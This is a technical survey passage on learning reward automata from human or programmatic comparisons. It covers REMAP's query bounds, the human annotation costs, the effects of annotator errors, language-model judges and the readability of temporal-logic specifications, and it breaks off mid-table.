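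REMAP stops because every counterexample leads to progress. Either the proposed automaton has too few states, or the solver has given some unknown a wrong value or hasn't yet seen all the classes of traces. Each new proposal has at least one more state or one more value that the learner knows for certain. Write $n$ for the number of states in the smallest correct automaton and $|\Sigma^O|$ for the number of possible outputs. The learner starts with one state and no certain values, so it needs at most

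$$n + |\Sigma^O| - 1$$

equivalence queries. For the bell example this gives $3 + 2 - 1 = 4$.

The number of comparisons depends on the number of different traces in the table, which is at most

$$\bigl(n + m(n + |\Sigma^O| - 1)\bigr)\,(1 + |\Sigma^I|)\,n$$

where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample and $|\Sigma^I|$ is the size of the alphabet. Hsiung and colleagues summarise this as growth in proportion to $mn^2$, which is correct for a fixed alphabet. But the alphabet matters a great deal in practice. For an automaton the size of the coffee task, with four states, two outputs and counterexamples of up to five labels, the limit is 1,160 traces with nine labels and 29,812 with 256.

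The guarantee also assumes that the teacher gives the exact value of every counterexample, as it did for bab. This amounts to answering a membership query, so REMAP doesn't learn from comparisons alone. The learner also receives the list of possible outputs in advance. In the bell example, the two possible outputs and their order were enough to fix the values. But if the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 10 and the learner has found only two classes of traces so far, the solver might choose 0 and 1 when the true values are 0 and 10. A counterexample's value can then correct the mistake.

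Hsiung and colleagues also describe weaker feedback, in which the teacher says only that the automaton's value for the counterexample is wrong, but their proofs and experiments use exact values.

### Tests with a program as teacher

The 14 test tasks came with handwritten reward machines. OfficeWorld tasks included delivering coffee and mail and patrolling several rooms. In CraftWorld, the agent had to collect materials and make tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards. A program with access to the true machine answered every question, and the researchers ran REMAP 100 times on each task.

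Hsiung and colleagues first had to repair the machines for six of the CraftWorld tasks. In these machines, two events in the same step could trigger transitions to two different states, so the researchers added a state for both events happening at once. An informal specification can leave this case undefined, but a REMAP teacher has to rank traces that cover every possible label.

In the exact version of the test, the program determined whether each proposed automaton agreed with the true one on every possible trace. REMAP found the right automaton in every run, as the theory requires.

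A teacher who can't make this comparison can test the proposal on random traces instead and accept it if no error turns up. To have probability at least $1 - d$ that the final automaton is wrong on no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of traces, the teacher must draw at least

$$m_k = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d} + k \ln 2\right)$$

traces for the $k$-th equivalence query. With a 1% error limit and 95% confidence, this means 369 traces for the first query and 647 for the fifth. An automaton with four states and two outputs needs at most five queries, or about 2,540 traces in all. The teacher has to know the right value of each one.

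The error limit applies to the random traces the teacher draws, which can differ greatly from the runs an agent produces. In these tests, every label was equally likely at every step. With 256 labels, fewer than one random trace in 65,000 starts with any particular pair of labels. An automaton could therefore be wrong about every trace that starts with a certain pair and still easily meet the 1% limit.

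Hsiung and colleagues judged the sampled version by how often the learned machine classified every trace in a large test set correctly. They also measured regret, the average reward an agent loses by training on the learned machine instead of the true one. As the teacher tested more traces per query, the share of machines with perfect classification approached 100% and regret approached zero on all 14 tasks. When the teacher tested few traces, it sometimes accepted a wrong machine, which REMAP then returned.

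For the exact version, the number of comparisons $C$ closely followed the trend

$$C = 0.2114\, N \ln N$$

where $N$ is the number of different traces in the final table. On this trend, a table of 10,000 traces takes about 19,500 comparisons, whereas L\* would fill it with 10,000 membership queries. Using comparisons instead of values therefore costs about twice as many questions at this size, and the ratio grows slowly. The sampled version generally asked for many more comparisons than the exact one.

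### When the teacher judges the whole run

REMAP assumes that the teacher ranks a trace by the output of its final state, which in a reward machine is the reward for the last step. In the coffee task, the trace "coffee, office" ends with a reward of 1. If the agent then picks up mail, the last step earns 0 because the task is already over. REMAP's teacher would rank this longer run below the shorter one and the same as a run that achieved nothing. A person who compares whole runs would probably call both deliveries successful.

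Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, present a follow-up called QUINTIC, which also accepts comparisons of total, discounted or multiplied rewards. This is closer to how reinforcement learning values a run, but it makes the inference harder. With totals, the learner can't always tell which of two steps earned more, as these two cases show:

| | Run A | Run B |
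|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3, then 1 (total 4) | 1, then 2 (total 3) |
| Case 2 | 3, then 2 (total 5) | 1, then 1 (total 2) |

In both cases, the teacher answers that A is ahead after both the first and second steps, and that each run is better with its second step than without it. But B's second step earned more in case 1, and A's earned more in case 2. Equal second steps could also produce these answers, so the learner may not know which unknowns to merge.

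QUINTIC therefore guesses, starting with the guess that makes as many unknowns equal as possible, because this tends to give a small automaton. If the guess leads to a contradiction or a wrong automaton, it goes back and tries another. It limits how many guesses it can make in a row and raises the limit step by step, so it can't follow one line of guesses forever.

QUINTIC learned all 25 automata in its tests, with a program as the teacher. On average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP, because each wrong guess can enlarge the table. On some automata with discounted rewards, the solver had to consider at least 1,000 undecided pairs, and some of the searches were slow. The learner was also told in advance whether the teacher was adding, discounting or multiplying the rewards. People don't always judge runs by one such rule, so even this richer version depends on a strong assumption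 about what a comparison means.

### Mixing comparisons with other questions

A membership query can be easier to answer than a comparison. Someone may know at once that a run failed but find it hard to choose between two successful runs. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner ask both kinds of question. Hsiung and colleagues say the method chooses between them according to how much effort each takes.

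A comparison can replace a membership query under the assumption that the teacher never prefers a failed run to a successful one. If the learner knows that run A succeeded and the teacher prefers run B to A, then B must have succeeded too. If A failed and the teacher prefers A to B, then B must also have failed. But if the teacher prefers a successful run A to B, the learner can't tell whether B failed or was just a worse success. REMAP doesn't have this problem because its teacher calls all runs in a class equal. Shah and colleagues tested their method on two types of specification and found that it often needed fewer membership queries. These specifications only separate success from failure, so the learned automaton is simpler than a reward machine with several values.

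*PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, extends L\* with preferences to learn a policy instead of a reward automaton. It uses a tree search to look for counterexamples instead of relying on a teacher to find them. The search looks for departures from the current policy that the preference oracle, its source of preferences, ranks higher. The designer also supplies safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. When the proposed policy breaks a rule, the system corrects the oracle.

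Fishell and colleagues demonstrate PALS on Taxi, a small game in which a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger, and compare it with Q-learning and tree search on game theory benchmarks. They also sketch a proof that PALS finds the best policy under certain assumptions about the game. These tests don't show whether anyone could recover a reward automaton this way. The search for counterexamples is still relevant, because people find it hard to look at an automaton and spot a trace that it gets wrong.

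### Learning from comparisons already collected

Rahmani and Fu use a fixed set of comparisons, with no further questions. Their preference automaton assigns a rank to each state and separately lists which ranks are better than others. It can therefore leave two ranks incomparable, like those of the supervisor's two middle outcomes in the bee-robot example.

Many automata fit any given set of comparisons. The simplest to build has a separate state for every trace in the set and each of its prefixes, but it can't be used to evaluate new traces. A smaller automaton has to treat different traces alike, which is how it generalises. Learners therefore usually look for the smallest automaton that fits.

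Rahmani and Fu prove that this problem is NP-complete. More precisely, they consider whether some preference automaton with at most $k$ states fits a given set of comparisons. Anyone who has a candidate automaton can check it quickly by running every trace through it. Finding one is harder, which they show by starting from an older problem. Suppose someone has a list of successful traces and a list of failed ones and wants the smallest ordinary automaton that separates them. Earlier researchers proved that this is NP-hard. Rahmani and Fu turn the two lists into comparisons by the following rules:

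- all successful traces are equal to each other;
- all failed traces are equal to each other;
- every successful trace is better than every failed one.

An automaton with $k$ states fits these comparisons if and only if an ordinary automaton with $k$ states separates the lists. An efficient algorithm for finding the smallest automaton that fits any set of comparisons would therefore also solve the older problem of separating the lists with the fewest states. That problem is NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

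This result concerns the worst case, so many practical sets may still be easy. It doesn't contradict REMAP's guarantee because REMAP, unlike a learner with a fixed set, can request the comparisons it lacks and gets a counterexample whenever its automaton is wrong.

#### Merging states

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm infers the automaton without trying every small one. It first groups traces that are equal, either directly or through a chain of equal pairs, and orders the groups. Then it builds a tree with one state for each trace and each prefix of a trace. A state has a rank if a trace from the set ends there, and is blank otherwise.

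The algorithm takes the states in order, shortest first, and tries to merge each one with an earlier state. It can merge two states if they have the same rank or if at least one is blank. If the same letter then leads from the combined state to two different states, the algorithm must merge those too, and so on. If any of these merges would combine two states with different ranks, the algorithm undoes the whole chain of merges and tries the next candidate.

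The worked example uses traces of *a*'s and *b*'s. The true automaton has four states, which record whether the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s so far are each odd or even. The tree has 15 states. The algorithm first tries to merge the state after *a* with the starting state. This would make the traces *a* and *aa* end in the same state, but the comparisons give them different ranks, so the merge fails. Merging the state after *aa* with the starting state succeeds, because two *a*'s restore an even count. The merges eventually reduce the 15 states to the correct four.

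The algorithm is fast, but because it never reconsiders a merge it has accepted, a missing comparison can lead it to the wrong automaton. Rahmani and Fu define a characteristic sample, a set of comparisons that rules this out. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The traces and their beginnings between them use every transition of the true automaton.
2. Wherever the algorithm might confuse two different states, the set contains traces with a shared ending that show the difference.
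3. At least one trace in the set ends in every state.
4. The comparisons, together with everything that follows from them, give the correct relation between any two traces in the set.

Given a characteristic sample, the algorithm always finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time. However, all four conditions refer to the true automaton or the true preferences. Rahmani and Fu could check them because they generated the comparisons from a known automaton. Someone with answers from real people can't check them directly, so they can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

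### How many comparisons the bee robot took

The bee-robot task had an alphabet of three letters, one for each kind of flower, and an automaton with four ranks. Rahmani and Fu generated random words (their term for traces) averaging three letters. They made ten samples of each size and had a program compare every word with a third of the words in its sample. In another experiment, the program compared every word with half of the words in its sample.

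With 700 words, comparing each with a third of the sample gives $700 \times 700/3 \approx 163{,}000$ pairings, or about 82,000 if the same pair in either order counts once. The comparison counts below use the lower figure:

| Words | Comparisons (a third) | Characteristic samples | Correct automata | Comparisons (half) | Characteristic samples | Correct automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 600 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
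| 100 | 1,700 | 0 | 3 | 2,500 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 6,700 | 3 | 6 | 10,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 15,000 | 3 | 3 | 22,500 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 27,000 | 4 | 4 | 40,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 42,000 | 4 | 4 | 62,500 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 8 | 8 | 90,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 82,000 | 8 | 9 | 122,500 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm found the right automaton from every characteristic sample and from some that weren't characteristic. Adding words didn't always help. When each word was compared with only a third of the others, the number of correct automata fell from six at 200 words to three at 300. With ten samples per row, some of this drop may be chance. But in the samples of 300 words or more, the only condition that failed in this experiment was the fourth, which concerns relations between words. If a word is never compared with another word of its own rank, directly or through a chain, the algorithm wrongly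 gives it a separate rank, and each added word is another chance for this to happen.

Comparing fewer words more thoroughly worked better. When each of 200 words was compared with half of the sample, 10,000 comparisons gave nine correct automata out of ten. When each of 700 words was compared with a third of the sample, matching that result took about eight times as many comparisons.

Most of these comparisons are unnecessary if the learner can choose the pairs. The task has only four ranks, so the learner needs to compare each new word with only one example of every rank found so far. This takes at most four comparisons per word, or 2,800 for 700 words instead of 82,000, and still gives the relation between every two words. The large numbers in the table therefore come mainly from pairing words at random. But collected comparisons are often paired more or less at random, and this task had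 only three possible events.

Computing time was no obstacle at this size. On an ordinary computer, the algorithm took about 29 seconds for 700 words when each word was compared with a third of the sample, and about 40 seconds when each was compared with half.

### What "scales to large automata" means

Hsiung and colleagues write that their experiments indicate that REMAP "scales to large automata". They support this with the proof that the number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states, and with the measured trend on 14 gridworld tasks. This is a strength, since a learner that had to try every possible automaton would fail much sooner. But the trend relates comparisons to the number of traces in the table, and that number depends heavily on the alphabet.

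The smallest possible table shows how heavily. REMAP needs at least one beginning for each state and has to extend each of these by every label. An automaton with $n$ states therefore needs at least $n|\Sigma^I| + 1$ different traces. For ten states, the measured trend then gives these rough minimum numbers of comparisons:

| Propositions | Possible labels | Traces in the smallest table | Comparisons on the trend |
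|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 2,561 | about 4,200 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 40,961 | about 92,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,761 | about 36 million |

Real tables are larger because they also contain counterexamples and extra endings. Allowing only one event per step cuts the smallest table for twenty propositions to 211 traces, so the designer's choice of events can matter more than the number of states.

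Automata learning is already used in industry. Hsiung and colleagues cite a 2016 experience report by Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager on using model learning and equivalence checking to help restructure legacy software without changing what it does. When engineers learn a model of existing software, the software can act as the teacher. The learner runs it on a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. Each answer is an actual value rather than a comparison and takes a little machine time, and the learner can try any sequence of inputs, however strange.

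REMAP's experiments use a program as the teacher, so they resemble this industrial setting more than learning from people. A program can easily answer 4,200 comparisons, but a person would need many hours, would get some wrong, and would also have to find a counterexample to each wrong automaton.

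## What human answers cost and what wrong ones do

Suppose a person replaces the program as REMAP's teacher. The task needs an automaton with five states and two outputs, success and failure, and no counterexample is longer than ten labels. With eight possible labels, REMAP's table then holds at most

$$\bigl(5 + 10\,(5 + 2 - 1)\bigr)(1 + 8)\times 5 = 2{,}925$$

different traces. The trend that Hsiung and colleagues measured, $0.2114\,N \ln N$ comparisons for $N$ traces, turns this limit into hours of work:

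| Possible labels | Most traces in the table | Comparisons on the trend | Hours at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,925 | about 4,900 | 21 |
| 256 | 83,525 | about 200,000 | 834 |

At 40 hours a week, 834 hours is about five months.

These figures come from applying a worst-case limit to a trend fitted to 14 small tasks, so they show the rough scale but can't predict how many comparisons a particular task would need. Real tables can be much smaller, but with 256 labels even the smallest possible table for five states has 1,281 traces, which means about 1,900 comparisons, or eight hours at 15 seconds each. The 15 seconds is also an assumption, and a person may need longer to compare two unfamiliar traces of ten labels.

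The person also has to check each automaton that REMAP proposes, for instance by giving a value for each of a random sample of traces rather than only comparing traces. For a 5% error limit and 95% confidence, the sample grows from 74 traces for the first check to 144 for the sixth, the last the theory allows. The six checks take up to 654 traces in total, or nearly three hours. A 1% limit raises the total to 3,256 traces and nearly 14 hours.

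A 5% limit is also very loose. In the coffee task, with nine equally likely labels and an average trace length of five, only a little over 1% of random traces end with a delivery. An automaton that never gives a reward is therefore well within the limit, and it would pass a check on 74 traces more than a third of the time.

Learning from a fixed set of comparisons doesn't take less human time. In Rahmani and Fu's bee-robot task, the 10,000 comparisons that gave nine correct automata out of ten would take a person 42 hours, and the largest set, 122,500 comparisons, would take 510 hours.

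Studies with real people are much smaller. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learns how to carry a mug of coffee, and the user study had ten comparisons per task. *CRED* (2026) tested only three conditions with its 25 participants, to avoid tiring them. Its method of choosing comparisons recovered the intended reward for a tabletop task with a median correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives.

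A few answers can be enough when the designer supplies the features that matter, such as distance from the laptop, and the learner only estimates how much each one counts. Learning an automaton leaves the learner far more to work out. With five states, eight labels and two outputs, there are about $10^{28}$ different automata. A comparison has three possible answers, so even a perfect questioner would need about 60 comparisons to distinguish all the automata. The gap between 60 and 4,900 comparisons leaves plenty of room for better learners, but ten answers can't be enough unless the learner already knows a great deal about the task.

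### One wrong answer

If a person answers correctly 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 4,900 answers are all right is

$$0.999^{4900} \approx 0.007$$

or under 1%. For a 95% chance, the person could make only one error in about 95,000 answers.

A single error can do a lot of damage. Part of REMAP's table for the coffee task looks like this, where $x$ and $y$ are unknown values and $y$ is the greater:

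| Beginning | Nothing added | Office added | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | $x$ | $x$ | no coffee |
| coffee | $x$ | $y$ | has coffee |

The two rows differ because "coffee, office" is better than "office". Now suppose the person notices only that both runs end in the office, and answers "equal". REMAP replaces $y$ with $x$:

| Beginning | Nothing added | Office added | Machine state |
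|---|---|---|---|
| empty | $x$ | $x$ | start |
| coffee | $x$ | $x$ | start |

The rows are now the same, so REMAP treats them as one state, and the automaton no longer tracks the coffee. The error also affects other traces, because REMAP merges whole classes. If 500 traces already share $y$ and 2,000 share $x$, one wrong "equal" between the classes makes all 2,500 equal.

Later checks can show that an answer is wrong without showing which one. The person might report that "coffee, office" is worth 1 and later that "office" is worth 0. Since $x$ can't be both, the solver finds no solution, and any of several thousand answers could be the wrong one. Many constraint solvers can list a small set of conflicting constraints, so a modified REMAP could ask the person to reconsider only the answers behind them.

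The opposite error, in which the person ranks one successful run above another because it looks tidier, is just as harmful. The table may then contain three levels of value when the task has only two outputs, in which case there is again no solution. REMAP also has few chances to notice a wrong answer early. Sorting methods such as quicksort reduce the number of questions by skipping those whose answers follow from earlier ones, so the learner rarely gets another answer to check the first against.

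### How often people disagree

People can agree closely on whether a single run succeeded. For *Hippo* (2026), two annotators judged 200 runs of web agents (programs that carry out tasks on websites) and disagreed on five. If each annotator errs independently at a rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the runs, so $e$ is about 1.3% here. At that rate, a person who judged all 2,925 traces in the smaller table would get about 37 wrong.

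Choosing the better of two runs is less certain. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had two annotators compare runs of agents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86. If chance agreement is 50%, the annotators agreed on 86% to 93% of pairs, which implies error rates of about 4% to 8%. Over 4,900 comparisons, that means between 180 and 390 wrong answers. These pairs were also fairly easy, since each matched a strong run with a lower-ranked one, and the researchers had already dropped pairs on which their model judges were inconsistent.

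Vaguer questions produce more disagreement. In *STRIDE* (2026), 50 paid annotators judged whether simulated movements matched a written description, and any two of them agreed only 66% of the time.

In REMAP, the answer "equal" must mean that two traces belong to exactly the same class. With two classes, it is the right answer for at least half of all randomly chosen pairs. But volunteers in the human study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025) were instructed to avoid it if they could. This makes sense for a neural reward model, which learns more from a clear choice, but it would deprive REMAP of the answer it needs most often.

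### Asking again

The obvious remedy is to ask several people and take the majority. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.0086$$

This is a large improvement, but 0.86% of 4,900 comparisons is still about 42 wrong ones, and the work grows to 24,500 answers, or 102 hours. Raising the chance that all the comparisons are correct to close to 95% takes 17 answers per question, or 83,300 answers and 347 hours.

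Voting works better when the learner tolerates the errors that remain. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) takes the scores people give an agent as it acts, turns them into comparisons, trains reward models for different users and combines them by voting. Across three environments, agents trained on the combined preferences did better than agents trained on an expert-designed reward. Pref-GUIDE learns neural reward models, which tolerate a few wrong comparisons.

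### Letting the automaton break some answers

An automaton can gain some of the same tolerance if the learner may ignore an answer at a price. It then looks for the automaton with the lowest total of

$$\text{size of the automaton} + c \times \text{number of answers it contradicts}$$

Parac and colleagues already use the ILASP search to weigh uncertain detections in this way, though not to handle wrong human answers. ILASP also accepts infinite penalties, which mark examples that the solution must fit. A designer could therefore give ordinary answers finite penalties and reserve infinite ones for a few answers that several people have checked.

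Probability theory suggests how high the price should be. If people err at a rate $e$, each answer that an automaton contradicts makes the whole set of answers less likely by a factor of $(1-e)/e$. In bits, the price is

$$c = \log_2 \frac{1-e}{e}$$

which is about 3.2 for an error rate of 10%. The size of the automaton can be measured in bits as well, as the length of its transition table. With eight labels, the table for six states is about 32 bits longer than the table for five. A sixth state is therefore worth adding only if it explains about ten more answers. With 256 labels, it has to explain about 315.

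Requiring a minimum number of answers to justify each state protects the automaton from stray errors, but it can also make the automaton miss rare requirements. Suppose people object to broken decorations, but only eight of the comparisons involve one. A learner that needs ten answers to justify a state will treat all eight as mistakes. Many safety rules could be missed this way because the events they forbid seldom occur in ordinary runs. The designer can avoid the problem by collecting extra comparisons about such events, but only if somebody has thought of them.

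The estimate above assumes that every mistake is equally likely. A learner could instead apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the automaton's outputs, so that it expects more mistakes when two traces are close in value. It could then also estimate how far apart the rewards are, which error-free comparisons can't reveal. The drawback is that a good automaton is harder to search for than a good neural network. A network can be trained through small changes to its weights, each of which slightly improves the fit. Redirecting one transition of an automaton can change the value of thousands of traces, so the learner has to try whole automata.

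There is some evidence that reward models fitted in this softer way work with feedback from real people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated runs, and the resulting reward models did only slightly worse than models trained on simulated ratings. However, these models were again not automata, and they were trained on ratings rather than comparisons.

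### Noise with a known limit

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, study a different kind of noise, in the numerical rewards. In their example, an agent mines gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same trace of events may earn 0.95 in one run and 1 in another, and no ordinary reward machine can output both numbers. If the traces differ, an ordinary learner may find a machine that fits, but that machine needs extra states just to represent price changes.

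A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards on each transition instead of a fixed reward. The learner is given a limit $\epsilon$ on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward is within $\epsilon$ of the machine's predicted average. When a reward falls outside this range, the learner either corrects the machine's averages or uses a constraint solver to find a new machine. Reward levels must be far enough apart that the noise doesn't hide the difference. In two case studies, this method worked better than ignoring the noise or averaging it out.

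The idea doesn't carry over easily to comparisons. The closest equivalent would be a person who can't see differences in value smaller than some limit and answers "equal" instead. If the limit is 0.15 and three runs are worth 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the person calls the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefers the third to the first. REMAP would merge all three and then reach a contradiction, although none of the answers was off by more than 0.15.

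### Errors that people share

All the arithmetic so far assumes independent errors. If people tend to make the same mistake, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 70% of people would choose the wrong run in a certain pair, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. Agreement rates don't reveal the problem, since people who share a mistake agree with each other.

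In *Residual Reward Models*, for example, five volunteers compared short clips of simulated robot movement, with the true total reward displayed above each one. In some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. If the goal is to learn what people like, the volunteers were right and the "true" reward was wrong. But if the goal is to recover a particular task, their choices were errors, and asking more volunteers would only reinforce them.

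Researchers often simulate imperfect teachers with B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) lists its five kinds, which would affect an automaton learner in different ways:

| Simulated teacher | What it does | Does asking again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | flips a small share of answers at random | yes |
| Stochastic | errs more often when two runs are close in value | yes, but slowly for close pairs |
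| Short-sighted | gives more weight to the end of a run | no |
| Skipping | declines to compare two poor runs | no |
| Equal | calls two similar runs equal | no |

The last column is inferred from how each teacher works. The short-sighted teacher matters most for reward automata, because an automaton is useful when early events change the value of later ones. Someone who has forgotten the coffee by the time the agent reaches the office will make the error in the table above, and so will anyone else who forgets early events.

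Research on L\*, the algorithm behind REMAP, also suggests that patterns in the errors matter more than their number. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Khmelnitsky (2022) ran L\* on devices that misclassify some traces and tested whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the faulty device was. L\* did well when the errors came from a random process but poorly when they were structured, because a small automaton can easily store a wrong rule but not thousands of unrelated exceptions. The tests used membership queries rather than comparisons, so they don't show how many wrong comparisons REMAP could tolerate.

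### An automaton learned from real people

There is little evidence from people teaching automata through comparisons. Smith and Wang's 2025 workshop paper, *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, used Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. They built a weighted finite automaton, whose transitions carry numbers, from people's choices between pairs of runs. The automaton tracked the agent's progress and gave it extra reward as it advanced. They report that agents guided by real human feedback learned tasks with ordered steps that they would not have learned otherwise.

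This result shows that imperfect human answers can produce an automaton good enough to help an agent, but it doesn't establish how much human effort that takes. The abstract calls the feedback "limited" but gives no number of participants or answers. Helping an agent is also an easier test than recovering the right automaton, since an automaton with several wrong transitions can still reward useful steps. Minigrid is also the same kind of small domain as OfficeWorld.

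### Models as teachers

A language model could answer 200,000 comparisons, but it may get some of them wrong. *Hippo* used a model to judge whether web agents had succeeded, and compared its verdicts with the annotators' in cases where both annotators agreed. The model matched 183 of 194, or 94.3%. At that rate, it would misjudge about 170 of the 2,925 traces in the smaller table.

The model's errors were also uneven across sites. It matched every human verdict on the shopping site and on Reddit, but only 84.6% on the map site. Repeating the question doesn't remove such errors, because the same model is likely to misjudge the same kind of run each time. *Aligning Agents via Planning* combines the scores of three model judges and keeps a pair only if a separate comparison confirms the result. This gives cleaner comparisons, but an exact learner can't always drop a difficult pair, since it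 may need that answer to distinguish two states.

People could check a sample of the model's answers instead of giving all the answers themselves. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 random answers and find no mistakes, which would take 12.5 hours. An error rate of 0.1% would still leave about 200 wrong answers among 200,000.

A model's mistakes do less harm if its answers only provide hints. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show pairs of images to a small vision-language model, a model that reads both pictures and text, and ask it which image is closer to the goal. From the answers they train a potential $\Phi(s)$, a score for how promising a state $s$ is. At each step, the agent gets its normal reward plus

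$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a whole run, nearly all these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every run from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same however wrong the model's answers were. Bad answers can only make learning slower.

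Müller and Kudenko found that this sped up learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks, even with a small model's less accurate answers. A loss function designed for wrong labels didn't improve the results. However, their method needs a correct reward for finishing the task, which someone learning a reward automaton doesn't have. The model also compared single images, so it couldn't judge whether events had happened in the right order unless the image showed it.

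### Answers that say more

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to get more information from each answer. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out that a choice between two runs carries at most one bit of information. In their example, a person always prefers the run where a robot picks up a large red box to the one where it picks up a small blue box. The person cares about size, but the answers fit a preference for red equally well.

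ReCouPLe lets the person add a reason for their choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent runs. The method then splits each run's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training pushes the reward model to account for the person's choice using the first part rather than the second. When the colours were swapped or the task changed in other ways, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods.

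Besides saving time, a person's reason for a preference could provide information that an automaton learner can't get from comparisons. In the modified office building, the only route to the office leads past the coffee machine, so no pair of runs can show that coffee matters. A person can make that clear in one answer by saying "because it brought the coffee". But ReCouPLe trains a neural reward model, so someone would still have to work out how to turn such a sentence into a constraint on an automaton's states and transitions.

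*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) also uses explanations to choose better questions. A language model reads what the person has said and proposes likely preferences, each a weighted sum of concepts such as safety or speed. The system updates these with the Bradley-Terry formula after every comparison. It then ranks pairs of runs by how uncertain the answer is, and asks about the first pair near the top that the language model predicts the person can answer. People can also skip a question. In tests on a Minigrid-based task and on route planning with real maps, this sped up learning and helped people answer. REMAP cannot choose or skip questions in this way, because it needs the relation between all the traces in its table.

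People can also comment on particular moments of a run. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to translate written feedback into labels for individual states. Such labels would suit an automaton well, because knowing the step where a run went wrong nearly identifies the transition responsible. But people often disagree about which step that is. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused an agent's run to fail. Pairs of students who examined the same run chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

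## Reading and checking a learned automaton

Someone has to decide whether to train an agent on a learned automaton. Supporters of reward automata say that people can inspect them, which can mean three things: a person can read the automaton and predict what it will reward, a program can prove that it has a certain property, or an auditor can tell whether it rewards what people actually want. Engineers call a check against a written requirement verification and a check against what people want validation, and an automaton can pass one and fail the other.

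### Can people read a specification?

There are good reasons to expect automata to be readable. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) points out that people can draw an automaton as a graph, follow each step by hand and compare the paths two traces take. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) claims that a reward automaton helps practitioners reason about what an agent is learning. But researchers rarely test such claims on readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, transparent or explainable. No one except the authors tried to interpret the results in any of these papers. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being easy for people to understand.

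Siu and his colleagues then ran the missing test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The participants considered a game of capture the flag on a grid, where blue robots have to avoid red ones, take a flag and bring it home. Each participant judged 30 cases, each consisting of the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for putting limits on measured quantities over intervals of time. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

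Participants received the specification as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. No format led to significantly better answers, although participants tended to prefer the text. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with the score was 0.28), but the people who had it were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants also tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly approving a specification is the worst kind of error in a reward audit, because it lets faulty machines through.

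Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, but the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, and accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. The result therefore doesn't show that people can read large specifications as well as small ones.

The same group tried to improve the result by making people work through examples. In the study by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, 55 participants judged ten specifications each. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red one. To see why this is hard, suppose the specification is

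$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,40]}(\text{at goal})$$

which means that the robot is at the goal at some step between 0 and 40. Most of the runs a reader imagines may win, but a run that arrives at step 35 also satisfies the formula, and it loses.

A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other participants had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". Some of them also got automatic feedback on whether their runs satisfied the specification.

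| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
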